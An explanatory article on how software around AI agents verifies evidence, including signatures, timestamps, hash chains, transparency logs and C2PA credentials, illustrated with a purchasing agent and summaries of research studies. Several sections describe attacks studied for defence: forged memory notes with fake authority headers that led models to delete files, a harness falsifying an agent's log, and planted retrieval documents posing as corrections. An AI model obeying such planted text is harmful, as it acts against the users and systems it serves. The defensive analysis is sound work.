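# How AI agents can verify the origin and integrity of evidence

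## What an agent can check about a piece of evidence

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads outside material, chooses an action and carries it out through tools such as email, a code interpreter or an ordering system. The material may be a web page, a file, a software package, a tool's output or a message from another agent. Whatever the agent relies on for a conclusion or an action is its evidence, and it often knows the sender only through that evidence. Cryptographers developed the main methods for checking such material well before these agents existed, for contracts, websites and software. Each method settles one narrow point, and much of the confusion about them comes from assuming that a passed check proves more than it does.

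Take a purchasing agent that buys fasteners for a factory. A supplier's price list reaches it by email: list number 41, with 236 lines. Steel bolts cost 8 cents apiece, down from 11. The supplier has 4,000 boxes in stock, and the prices hold until the end of the month. The agent must decide whether to order, and there are five things it would like to know:

- Who produced the list? (its origin)
- Has anyone altered it since? (its integrity)
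- Is it current, or is somebody passing off an old list as a new one? (its freshness)
- Has someone left anything out?
- Is its content true?

Cryptography can answer the first three questions if certain keys have stayed secret and certain outside parties do their job. It can only partly answer the fourth, and this requires an additional mechanism, usually a public log or a second record that somebody else keeps. It cannot answer the fifth.

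Three papers from 2026 describe what an agent can and cannot verify about a piece of evidence. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) lists the claim each mechanism supports, the assumption it needs and its limits. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, a protocol for recording the decisions of AI systems, defines three levels of assurance: the record is consistent with itself; its author holds a key that the verifier accepts; and an independent witness confirms that the chain of records is recent and that nobody has removed records from its end. In *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, Li and Xia (2026) look beyond cryptography and also ask whether a genuine record is enough for the decision at hand. Abak's protocol is an experimental beta and the other two papers are purely conceptual, so all three are more useful as guides to what to check than as evidence that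 any system works.

### Origin and integrity

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. If the agent has the hash of list 41 from a source it trusts, its software can hash the file that arrived and compare the two hashes.

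Reordering the fields of a price list in JSON, a common text format for data, changes its hash but not its meaning. Both sides therefore convert the file to an agreed form before hashing it, which is called canonicalisation. Abak's protocol also rejects any file in which the same field name occurs twice, before ordinary parsing begins. If one line has two "unit price" fields, 8 cents and 80 cents, one program may keep the first and another the last, so the program that checks the list and the program that places the order could get different prices from the same bytes.

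A hash also does not show who produced it. Anyone who can replace the list in transit can also replace a hash sent with it, and Abak concedes that at his lowest level a forger can fabricate an entire, internally consistent chain of records.

A digital signature closes that gap. The supplier generates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one and hands out the public one. To sign list $L$, it computes the hash $H(L)$ and combines it with the private key:

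$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(L))$$

The agent's software hashes the list $L'$ that it received and runs $\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(L'), s)$. The result is "valid" only if the two hashes agree and the matching private key produced $s$. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested this on messages passed between agents. Verification failed for all 900 one-byte changes and all 600 signatures made with another agent's key. The mathematics predicts these results, so the test mainly confirms that the implementation was sound.

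The agent still has to know whose public key it is using. A key included in the list proves nothing, because a forger would include his own. The usual solution is a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority that a given public key belongs to a given party. The software verifies the authority's signature and, if necessary, the signature of each authority above it, until it reaches a root key that the factory has already chosen to accept. It also checks the name, the validity dates and whether the authority has revoked the certificate, for instance because a thief copied the private key. The factory doesn't need a certificate authority for a long-standing supplier if it stored the supplier's public key when they signed their first contract.

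Some certificates identify a running program but no company. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that such a credential authenticates "the container and not the content". It establishes which process an agent is communicating with, but does not guarantee what that process will do next.

When an authority revokes a key, it may be unclear whether earlier signatures made with that key still count. Suppose the supplier signed the list on the 1st and the authority revoked the key on the 5th. Li and Xia hold that the key's status at the time of the signature matters, not its status today. Abak's stricter protocol drops the record to the lowest level once the key is no longer valid, whatever date the producer wrote in the record. For a purchase, the stricter rule seems safer, since a thief who has the key can write any date he likes.

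### Why an encrypted connection is not enough

Suppose the agent downloads the list from the supplier's website over TLS, the protocol behind "https". The server uses its certificate to prove that it controls the web address, and the two sides agree on shared secret keys. Each chunk of data then carries a short tag computed with one of these keys, and the tag no longer matches if someone changes the data on the way. The agent can therefore check the list's origin and integrity reasonably well while downloading it.

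After the transfer, the purchasing agent has only a plain file. Keeping the authentication tags would not help, because the agent held the same keys as the server and could have computed valid tags for any list. *Signed but Not Safe* makes the same point about agents that authenticate messages with a shared key: the key does not show which agent sent a message, and it cannot safely be given to an outside verifier, who could then forge messages too. If the purchasing agent forwards the list to a second agent that approves payments, the second agent must rely on the first agent's claim about where the list came from, unless the document itself carries a signature, which is forwarded with it.

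The encrypted connection also authenticates only the server. An attacker who breaks into the web server can send an altered list over a valid connection, but cannot sign that list if the supplier keeps the signing key on another machine.

### Freshness

A valid signature doesn't show that a document is current. For example, a supplier's price list from March, List 38, has bolts at 11 cents. In October, a middleman who earns a commission resends it to a factory. The signature is still valid because the supplier did sign the list, so the factory accepts it and overpays by 3 cents a bolt. This is called a replay attack. An expiry date inside the signed part of the list is the easiest defence and often a sufficient one.

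A trusted timestamp shows, in Brömme's account, that a document existed no later than the stated time. To get one, the supplier sends the hash of the signed list to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs the two together. Anyone can later check the result, and the authority never sees the prices. The timestamp sets no limit on how old the document is, so the middleman can have the March list stamped in October and get a valid October stamp. Timestamps are useful for the revocation puzzle, because a stamp from the 2nd shows that the signature existed before the revocation on the 5th. It also shows that the signature existed before the theft, if the supplier can show that the theft happened after the 2nd.

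A nonce gives the other bound. The agent picks a large random number, sends it with its request for prices, and the supplier signs the list together with that number. Nobody could have known the number in advance, so the signature must be younger than the request. With both tools in use,

$$t_{\text{request}} \le t_{\text{signature}} \le t_{\text{stamp}}.$$

Using a nonce requires the supplier to sign every answer separately, so the private key has to be on a networked machine, where it is easier to steal. The nonce also shows only that the signature is recent. If the supplier's database still holds the March prices, its server will put a new signature on them. A careful supplier also includes the buyer's name in the signed part, so that nobody can reuse one customer's quotation for another. Li and Xia call this audience binding and list it among the measures that can expose a replay.

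### Completeness

Nobody can delete a line from list 41 without invalidating its signature, but checking the signature can't detect two other kinds of omission. Someone may withhold a whole document, such as list 42, which adds a surcharge for small orders. Or the supplier may never have written the surcharge down.

Against the first kind the supplier can number its lists and put into each one the hash of the list before it. This is a hash chain. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the rule as

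$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}),$$

where $r_i$ is the record, $\|$ means "joined to", and $h_0$ is the hash of an agreed starting value. If the agent holds lists 40 and 42, the gap is plain. If somebody changes list 40, its hash changes and list 41 no longer fits. But whoever writes the chain can change an early record and recompute everything after it, so some outsider has to hold a recent $h_i$ for comparison. The end of the chain is weak too. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that the last record has no successor to carry its hash, which is worst in an agent's log, because the final verdict stands there. Likewise lists 1 to 41 form a faultless chain on the day after list 42 came out. The agent has to learn the latest number from someone other than the party who might be hiding it.

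Transparency logs serve this purpose using a structure called a Merkle tree. The log operator hashes every record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that list 41 is among the records, the operator supplies only the neighbouring hashes on the path from list 41 to the root, and the agent's software recomputes the root from those hashes and list 41. For $n$ records, the proof needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes, or about 20 for a million records. A similarly short proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's tree unchanged. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the design from Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps, through Crosby and Wallach's efficient proofs, to Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates that applied it at internet scale.

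In such a log the operator may only add entries, and signs the root at intervals. Our supplier would submit the hash of each price list along with its number. The agent asks for the proof that list 41 is in the log, and it asks a monitor, a program that reads every new entry, whether the supplier has logged a list 42. This also deals with a supplier who shows one "list 41" to the factory and a different "list 41" to the factory's auditor, an attack known as equivocation. Either both versions stand in the log for everyone to see, or one of them is missing and its reader rejects it. The log operator could of course equivocate as well and keep two trees. Abak accepts that a dishonest witness can sign conflicting histories and that only a comparison between observers will expose it. He also warns that a bare hash is poor protection for content that people can guess: a competitor could hash every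 plausible price until one matched. (Commitments, values that fix a secret without showing it, avoid this.)

None of this helps detect the surcharge that the supplier never wrote down. A log can be intact and still lack an event, so Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, treat completeness as a separate condition from integrity. Checking it requires somebody to compare the log with a record that the log's writer does not control. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested both kinds of check. They added a hash chain to the log kept by the program that runs a coding agent, then made that program falsify the log while writing it. The program dropped a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence that the model never produced in 14 others, and the hash chain verified in all 28. In another set of runs, they kept a second ledger outside the program,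 at the points where all traffic with the model had to pass, and compared the two mechanically. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

That is a strong result, but a purchase rarely has one point through which everything must pass. The factory can still compare the list with what it should contain. Brömme proposes measuring coverage as $C = M / N_{\text{expected}}$, where $N_{\text{expected}}$ is the number of items that should be there and $M$ is the number that someone has observed. If the framework contract covers 240 articles and list 41 has prices for 236 of them, $C$ is about 0.98, and the agent should ask about the other four. The expected number has to come from the contract, because if the factory counted the lines of the list instead, the missing articles would be left out of both numbers and $C$ would always be 1.

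### Truth

Some statements in the list are true because the supplier issued them. A price of eight cents a bolt is an offer, and the supplier's own signature is about the best possible evidence that it made the offer. (Whether the offer binds the supplier is a legal question, which Li and Xia treat separately from verification.) "4,000 boxes in stock," however, is a claim about a warehouse, and the signature shows only that the supplier made the claim.

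A signed list can still be false, because the supplier may be lying, a clerk may have mistyped, or an intruder may have changed the database an hour before the signing. In *Signed but Not Safe*, the experimenters planted errors in messages before the sending agent signed them, and all 129 passed verification. Abak writes, "A valid signature does not make a producer honest." Li and Xia use the term evidence laundering for cases where a compromised system wraps false content in a well-formed signed envelope. More elaborate proofs would still depend on the supplier's stock record being accurate. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what software a distant machine is running, could show that an unmodified program compiled the list. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a statement about secret data and reveals nothing else about the data, could show that the stock record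 lists more than 4,000 boxes.

The remaining check is ordinary corroboration. Li and Xia ask for support beyond the producer's own signature, with more required when more is at stake. This support can come from a source the producer does not control, the other party's records, or an assessor who states what he examined and how. For a few boxes of bolts, a small first order might be enough. They concede that their scheme cannot detect collusion among all the accepted sources.

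### The checks in order

For a signed price list, the software around the agent would go through these steps, each of which stops a particular attack.

1. It reads the raw bytes and rejects the file if the format is broken or a field name occurs twice. This stops alteration by ambiguity, where two programs extract different prices from one file.
2. It takes the supplier's public key from the factory's records or from a certificate. With a certificate it follows the signatures up to an accepted root and checks name, dates and revocation. This stops impersonation by someone who signs with a key of his own.
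3. It brings the list into canonical form, hashes it and verifies the signature, using the algorithm that the factory has on file for this key and ignoring any label in the list that names another. This stops alteration, and also the impersonator who attaches the supplier's real certificate but lacks the private key.
4. It compares the nonce with the one it sent, the buyer's name with the factory's, and the expiry date with today's date. This stops replay.
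5. It compares the list's number and the hash of the preceding list with the latest entry that the monitor reports, and the articles with the contract. This catches a withheld list and missing lines, within the limits of what the factory knows to expect.
6. It verifies the proof that the list is in the transparency log, and compares the log's signed root with a root that another observer received. This exposes different histories for different readers.

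Sometimes a verification step cannot run because the revocation service is down or the log is unavailable. Abak's protocol records this outcome as neither a pass nor a failure. The factory then needs a rule for what to do next, such as wait, cap the order or ask a person.

### Keeping the checks outside the model

One reason to have a program do these checks, rather than the language model that reads the list, is that a model can't reliably compute a hash itself. SHA-256 processes a file in blocks of 64 bytes, with 64 rounds of operations on each, and one wrong bit anywhere spoils the result. A language model produces probable text, and a hash that is only probably right is useless for checking a file. A capable model can write and run a program that computes the hash correctly, in which case the program does the checking.

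A deeper objection is that everything reaches the model as text in its context, the material it works from, and anyone can type "signature verified" at the top of a price list. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, studied this with forged notes in an agent's memory. One forged note had an invented high-authority header and an order to delete all files, and it was placed beside a genuine note with an instruction to keep them. Under a permissive system prompt, three models from 2025 called the deletion tool in 100 percent of 150 trials. When the prompt asked one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, to analyse first, two blind judges found at most 1 response in 150 that identified the claim of authority as fabricated. These are worst-case figures for one attack text. Over 50 wordings and 29 model endpoints, the average rate was 1.21 percent by the rule Leong fixed before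 collecting the data, and 12.9 percent by a broader rule he chose afterwards. But the attacker picks the wording, so a low average is not very reassuring. A casual request that gave a reason and claimed no authority worked on all ten endpoints he tried it on.

Leong then put the checks into ordinary code that inspected each record before it reached the model, an arrangement known as an admission check. The code rejected all 750 forged, tampered, replayed and unsigned records. Leong calls this a test of correctness, since such checks are deterministic by construction, and it does not measure how they would hold up against an attacker who adapts to them. Under the same arrangement, list 41 would enter the purchasing agent's context only after the six steps, and the ordering system would look up the result of those steps itself rather than rely on the model's report.

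Few agent systems seem to make their own records verifiable. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, also found little reporting of logs protected against tampering.

Even when an admission check works, a sender with valid credentials can persuade the model to do something foolish. In Leong's trials, an intermediary with genuine permission to delete files in one folder induced deletions there in 31 of 42 attempts, and every check passed. A supplier with a valid certificate and a persuasive covering letter could influence an agent in much the same way.

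## An experiment on how models judge sources from text alone

Most of what an agent reads has no signature, and even signed content can be false, so the language model often has to judge a source by its text alone. Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran more than a million trials in *Trust, but Don't Verify* to test how well models do this. Sources gained a lot of influence over the models by describing a sensible method and quoting statistics, and they kept most of it when the statistics were impossible.

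In each trial the model is an assistant in a work chat where four sources disagree about a number, and somebody asks it for a best estimate. In one chat, an investment firm wants to know what share of its customers a young company retains. A senior partner guesses 85 percent, a bank's research gives 82, an outside company gives 80, and the firm's own analyst gives 49. The other two chats are about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease. The experimenters wrote the analyst's message in six ways:

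- the bare number
- the number with a sensible method (18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts)
- the same method with a valid 95 percent confidence interval, 46 to 52
- the same method with an impossible interval, 48.97 to 49.03
- technical jargon that does not suit the task
- the same jargon with a statistic attached

The narrow interval is impossible because with 2,400 accounts, the margin of error is about $1.96\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.51/2400} \approx 0.02$, so the interval should run from roughly 47% to 51%. An interval 0.06 points wide would take more than ten million accounts. In the disease chat, the impossible statistic is a correlation of 0.97 between two data sources so noisy that their correlation can't exceed about 0.75. The advertising chat has a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so a permutation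 test, which compares the actual division with all the others, can't produce a p-value below about 0.0003.

### Measuring reliance on one source

Pradhan and Goley measure the analyst's pull with a Source Preference Index:

$$\mathrm{SPI} = \frac{\text{estimate} - \text{consensus}}{\text{claim} - \text{consensus}}$$

The consensus is the mean of the other sources. An SPI of 0 means the model ignored the analyst, and an SPI of 1 means it adopted his number. A plain average of all four numbers would give an SPI of 0.25.

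In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's interval seemed "unrealistically precise", and then that it would estimate "around 52-55%". Taking the midpoint, 53.5, as its estimate, with a consensus of 82 and a claim of 49:

$$\mathrm{SPI} = \frac{53.5 - 82}{49 - 82} = \frac{-28.5}{-33} \approx 0.86$$

The model identified the problem, but its estimate still moved 86 percent of the way to the analyst's number. The index doesn't show whether this was a mistake, because the company is invented and has no true retention rate. It is more informative to compare two trials that differ only in whether the statistics are possible.

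### What the six models did

The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. When the analyst alone disagreed with the other three sources, a sensible method with valid statistics raised the SPI by 0.445 on average compared with giving only the number. Unsuitable jargon had little effect. Valid statistics raised the SPI somewhat more than the method alone, and impossible statistics added about 74 percent as much as valid ones. Disclosing conflicts of interest changed the SPI by only 0.018, and presenting the person who asked as senior had no measurable effect.

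The experimenters also showed each model the analyst's message by itself and asked for a statistical review. All six models identified the impossible interval in 95 to 100 percent of reviews. Five identified the impossible correlation in at least 75 percent of reviews, while GPT-5.4 did so in 20 percent. The models caught the p-value error in only 0 to 23 percent. They also criticised every valid claim, so such a review would be a poor filter.

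Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated statistics but don't use this ability when they combine sources. Their appendix suggests a more mixed picture. It gives the analyst's share of the total influence that the four sources had on the estimate, where 25 percent would be equal weight. For Opus 4.5 the figures are:

| Chat | Flaw identified in review | Share, method only | Share, valid statistics | Share, impossible statistics |
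|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising return | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention chat, Opus and Sonnet gave the impossible interval no credit, and GPT-5.4 gave it almost none. Arguably it should have counted against the analyst, since reporting such an interval is a reason to doubt the rest of his work. In the advertising chat, the models rarely saw the flaw even in review, though there was arguably little to see, since the message never mentions a permutation test and other tests can give a p-value of 0.00003. The disease chat best supports the paper's thesis. Opus nearly always caught the impossible correlation in review, yet the analyst had more influence when he reported it than when he reported a valid one.

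### Asking the models to check

Telling the model to evaluate all sources critically helped almost not at all. A checklist helped more. It told the model to ask whether each interval or p-value fitted the sample size, whether any correlation exceeded known upper limits, and whether the method suited the study, and to give less weight to any source that failed. The checklist is an unrealistically generous test, because its writer has to know beforehand what will be wrong.

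The checklist seems to have helped somewhat, but far too little to make the model a dependable checker. For Opus, the SPI fell from 0.67 to 0.28 with impossible statistics, but it also fell from 0.68 to 0.50 with valid ones, which is a real drawback. Pradhan and Goley judge that the checklist produced general suspicion and no discrimination. "No discrimination" seems too harsh, because the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus and widened by 0.05 to 0.18 in the other five models. "General suspicion" also describes Qwen and OLMo poorly, since they relied more on the analyst under the checklist whether his statistics were valid or not.

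### What the probes found

The experimenters also trained probes on the internal activations of the two open models, Qwen and OLMo. A probe is a simple classifier used to find out what information a model's activations contain. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on one chat and tested on another could tell a sensible method from jargon, with mean scores of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. Their scores for telling valid statistics from impossible ones were close to guessing, at 0.52 and 0.56.

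When the models saw only the analyst's message, the scores for statistics rose to 0.87 and 0.88. That average overstates how well the probes did, since it counts a probe that gets everything backwards as perfect, and several probes involving the disease chat got everything backwards. The information is sometimes present in the full chat too, since a probe trained and tested on retention chats alone reached 0.995 in OLMo. But the models appear to lack a signal for "these numbers can't be right" that works across subjects.

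Pradhan and Goley suggest that published statistics are nearly always consistent with the method described beside them, so training does little to teach a model to check. They don't test this directly, but they followed OLMo through four stages of its later training. Over those stages, its SPI gap between sensible method and jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

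The chats were constructed, each with four sources in much the same arrangement, so an agent reading long documents may behave differently. Newer Claude and GPT models have since been released, and the blind spot may be smaller in them, but the experiment didn't test them.

### Track records and shared origins

A second experiment includes some newer models and tests cues other than statistics. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 invented scenarios with conflicting reports. In one test, a source that had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports contradicted one that had been right in 4 of 8. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which report it accepted. Then they swapped the two records and measured how often the model's choice changed.

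Several models named the better source almost every time but differed widely in how much that affected their choices. The swap moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 33, GPT-5.4's by 6 and Qwen3.8-27B's by 0. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct. But if the two sources err independently and nothing else separates them, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the one with the better record, so a model that ignores the swap is not using useful information.

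Prompting helped more here than it did with statistics. Restating the facts about each source raised the effect of the swap in Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to about 26. Organising the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout.

The same experiment varied where agreement came from. Repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choice by 2 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same observation moved it by about 6. Giving the second speaker his own observation instead of the shared one made a difference of about 59 points. A careful reader would behave in roughly the same way. However, the scenarios stated who had observed what, and web pages rarely include that information.

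### Why eight signed copies are one report

Suppose a laboratory reports that a type of bolt holds its rated load, and eight distributors each sign and publish a copy of the report. The purchasing agent finds all eight copies. Every signature is valid, but the copies all report the same test.

Bayes' rule shows why the copies add nothing. Let $r_1$ be the first copy the agent reads, let $r_2$ to $r_8$ be the others, and let $T$ and $F$ mean that the bolt does or does not hold the load. Then

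$$\frac{P(T \mid r_1,\dots,r_8)}{P(F \mid r_1,\dots,r_8)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \cdot \frac{P(r_1 \mid T)}{P(r_1 \mid F)} \cdot \prod_{i=2}^{8} \frac{P(r_i \mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}, T)}{P(r_i \mid r_1,\dots,r_{i-1}, F)}$$

A distributor who only copies the laboratory's report will publish the same text whether or not the bolt holds, so every factor in the product is 1. Suppose the laboratory is four times as likely to pass a good bolt as a bad one. A passing report then raises even odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent, whether there is one copy or eight. Passing eight independent tests of the same quality would give $4^8$, or 65,536 to 1. A distributor who ran its own test before signing would add a factor of its own, but its signature on the laboratory's report doesn't show that it ran one.

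Language models can give evidence too much or too little weight because of how software lays out the search results. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) showed four small open models 160 words from one document, either as one record or as four, with the same words in the same order. Splitting the words into four records raised the probability of the answer they supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Combining four separate sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points.

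Part of this came from the extra headers and separators around four records. When the experimenters made the layout and length identical, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, though all 16 were still in the same direction. Another test used product claims that restated one marketing brief in four styles, and claims from four separate studies. Two of its eight results went in the opposite direction, and the order of presentation had large effects. The number of records clearly influences these models, but a fixed discount could not correct for it.

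Grouping records by origin before the model reads them would be better. If the distributors pass on the laboratory's file unchanged, software can match the eight copies by hash and count them once. Matching by hash fails if each distributor rewrites the report. In Liu and colleagues' rewritten marketing claims, hash comparison found none of the shared origins. Comparing the claims by meaning separated the shared origins from the independent ones, but the claims were tidy texts written for the experiment.

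Liu and colleagues also prove that no method using only the text can always succeed. The same eight pages could come from eight laboratories that each tested the bolt and reached the same result, or from eight writers who reworded one laboratory's report. Any rule that uses only the text must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The agent needs information from outside the text, such as signed records of what each page draws on. Eight different signing keys aren't enough to show that the pages are independent, because one company can own all eight.

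### Planted documents

Attackers can exploit both weaknesses. Many agents answer questions by searching a collection of documents and putting the best matches into the model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can add a document to the collection can try to plant an answer.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies planted documents that present a false answer as a recent correction and attribute it to several authorities. The endorsements are invented, but they make a single page look like a consensus of independent sources. The attack often worked on the four small models the researchers tested, with small document collections and no defences. The result shows the weakness exists, but it is a poor guide to how often such an attack would succeed against a current, defended system.

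Older attack success rates are only of historical interest. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) cite a success rate of more than 90 percent for PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack. In their own tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack succeeded 64 to 87 percent of the time, and a filter placed between the search and the model reduced that to between 3 and 14 percent. The filter drops documents that don't resemble the majority of the search results, and documents that open by repeating the question. In doubtful cases, it also uses a model to check whether a document contradicts what the model already believed, and keeps the document if there is evidence of a legitimate update.

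That last exception looks risky, since a fake correction is built to resemble a legitimate update. Lu and colleagues tested no defences, so their results don't show whether the filter would admit one. A deeper limitation is that the filter checks a document's content but not its origin. If a page claims that a standards body endorses it, an admission check could look for that body's signature. For now, a missing signature is only weak evidence of fraud, because most genuine pages don't have one.

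### Labels that claim a verified origin

A natural next experiment would mark each source "origin verified" or "origin unknown" and measure how the mark changes the model's estimate. None of the experiments above does this with both true and forged labels. In the closest one, by Zhang and colleagues, a record presented as trusted settles the dispute. Eleven of the 13 models then gave the right answer at least 96 percent of the time, but the record was always genuine. Leong's forged memory notes had an invented header of authority, but he measured whether models obeyed an instruction, not how much they believed a report. A suitable experiment may already exist, but a proper search for one has not been done yet. Liao's *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), which Liu and colleagues cite, would be a sensible place to start.

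A model can't tell a genuine text label from an exact copy, so how useful a forged label is to an attacker depends on how much weight models give such labels, which is an open question. If they give them a lot of weight, the software around the model has to remove any label it did not write itself.

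## Signed photographs and documents: Content Credentials

Content Credentials is a standard for labelling photographs, video and documents with their origin in a form that software can check. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded the coalition in 2021, according to C2PA's *News* page. An agent can use the credentials to find out which camera or program signed a file and whether the file has changed since. It can't use them to find out whether a picture's caption is accurate, and many pictures on the web have no credentials.

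Suppose a news site reports that a flood has hit the bolt supplier's warehouse and shows a photograph of pallets in floodwater. If the report is right, the factory's purchasing agent should order elsewhere today. If the photograph comes from another flood or an image generator, the agent would give up a good price by switching suppliers unnecessarily.

### From the camera to the news site

When the photographer presses the shutter, her camera writes several statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. One gives the camera model and the location, one contains a small preview image, and one records that the camera created the file. Another, the hard binding, contains a hash of the image. In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) requires exactly one hard binding in every standard manifest. (Version 2.4 has since come out.)

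The camera then hashes each assertion, lists the hashes in a record called the claim, and signs the claim:

$$b = H(\text{image}), \qquad C = \big(H(a_1), \dots, H(a_n)\big), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{camera}}, C)$$

Here $b$ is the content of one of the assertions $a_i$. The signature covers only the claim, but the claim contains a hash of each assertion and one assertion contains a hash of the image, so changing a single pixel makes the check fail. The assertions, claim and signature form the manifest, which the camera stores inside the image file.

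A file can't contain its own hash, so the camera leaves the part that holds the manifest out of $b$. A signer can leave out other parts too, and anyone can then change those parts without changing the hash. The validator, the software that checks the file, reports these extra omissions as information and not as a failure, so the agent should pay attention to them.

Next the photographer crops the picture and brightens it in an editing program. The program validates the camera's manifest, records the result, and writes a second manifest with a list of its own actions, a hash of the new image and its own signature. The second manifest also has an "ingredient" assertion containing the hash of the first manifest, which the program copies into the new file. A C2PA white paper (2025) distinguishes three kinds of ingredient: a parent is the direct predecessor of a file, as the camera's picture is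 here; a component is a part of the file, such as a clip in a longer video; and an input is material that helped to make it, such as the prompt given to an image generator.

Unlike the price lists, this provenance chain has a gap. After the crop, the camera's hash no longer matches the image, so the validator compares the image only with the newest manifest. The camera's signature still proves what the camera recorded about the original, but the original is no longer in the file. If the editing program recorded a crop but actually painted in a metre of water, every hash and signature check would still pass, so the agent has to trust that the program recorded its edits accurately. It can roughly compare the image with the camera's signed preview, if nobody has removed it.

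Finally, the news site's publishing software resizes the picture and signs a third manifest. The newspaper doesn't sign it because, under the present rules, only tools sign manifests, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. A publisher adds its name through a separate identity assertion, which it signs with its own certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for checking these certificates, though inclusion on the list is not a judgement of the quality or truth of what they publish. To find out whether a particular newspaper has put its name to the picture, an agent has to check the identity assertion as well.

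The agent may never see the camera's manifest, because IPTC advises publishers to delete all earlier manifests and write a new one. Revealing when and where a photograph was taken can endanger the photographer or a source. The standard also allows a later signer to remove only individual assertions from an earlier manifest and declare the removal, but IPTC reports that many tools don't support this well yet. If a publisher follows IPTC's advice, the agent has to take the publisher's word for everything that happened before publication.

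### What the validator checks

The validator is ordinary software, so it fits well into an admission check. C2PA leaves the order of the phases open, but a sensible sequence would be:

1. It looks for manifests in the file. If there are none, it can try an address that the web server sent along or a separate file with the ending ".c2pa". The last manifest in the set is the active one.
2. It reads the active manifest's claim and rejects the manifest if the claim has a broken format or there is more than one.
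3. It checks the timestamp, if there is one, and then follows the signer's certificate up to an authority that it accepts.
4. It verifies the signature on the claim.
5. It looks for evidence that the authority has revoked the certificate.
6. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim. An assertion that the claim doesn't list is a reason for rejection, as is a listed one that is missing.
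7. It checks the ingredients against the hashes that later manifests contain.
8. It hashes the image and compares the result with the hard binding.

C2PA defines three validation levels. A manifest is Well-Formed if it follows the format rules. It is Valid if, in addition, its signature verifies, the signature was made within the certificate's validity period, and the validator has not found the certificate revoked. It is Trusted if the certificate also traces back to an accepted authority.

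Programs often get a less detailed answer. *Enum ValidationState*, a docs.rs page for a C2PA software library, lists only three results: Invalid, Valid and Trusted. "Invalid" can also mean that somebody turned off validation in the settings. The purchasing agent's software should therefore read the detailed codes behind the result, which distinguish an altered image from a missing assertion or an expired certificate.

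The codes matter even when the result is good. A validator can ask the certificate authority online whether a certificate has been revoked, but C2PA makes this query optional because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. If the validator skips the query or gets no reply, it records a code for that, and the manifest can still be Trusted. For a large order, the factory could require a completed revocation check.

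### The trust lists

"Trusted" means that the signer's certificate leads to an authority on a list. C2PA maintains one list of authorities that issue certificates for cameras and software, and another of timestamp authorities. Without the second list, a forger with a stolen key could run his own timestamp service and stamp his pictures with a date before the theft. The protection is incomplete because version 2.3 of the specification doesn't require validators to check whether a timestamp authority's own certificate has been revoked.

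C2PA lets a user add other authorities to the list of signers and keep a private "address book" of individual certificates. If the supplier signs its own photographs, the factory can store the supplier's certificate there, much as it stored the key for the price lists.

Products get onto the official list through a conformance programme, which began on 4 June 2025. It covers products that write credentials, products that check them, and certificate authorities. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) reports that by 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, over 120 more companies had expressed interest, and the programme had a queue. A passing product's certificate records a security level, based on how well the product protects the signing key and the path from sensor to signature. An agent could require a higher level when more money is at stake.

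The programme is new, and many products in use have not gone through it. A genuine photograph from an older camera may therefore get the same "valid, but not trusted" result as a forgery.

### What the agent may conclude

| Result | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted signer | A product with an accepted certificate signed this file, and the parts covered by the hash have not changed since | The picture shows the supplier's warehouse |
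| Valid signature, unknown signer | Whoever holds this key signed the file, and the covered parts have not changed since | The signer is who the certificate names |
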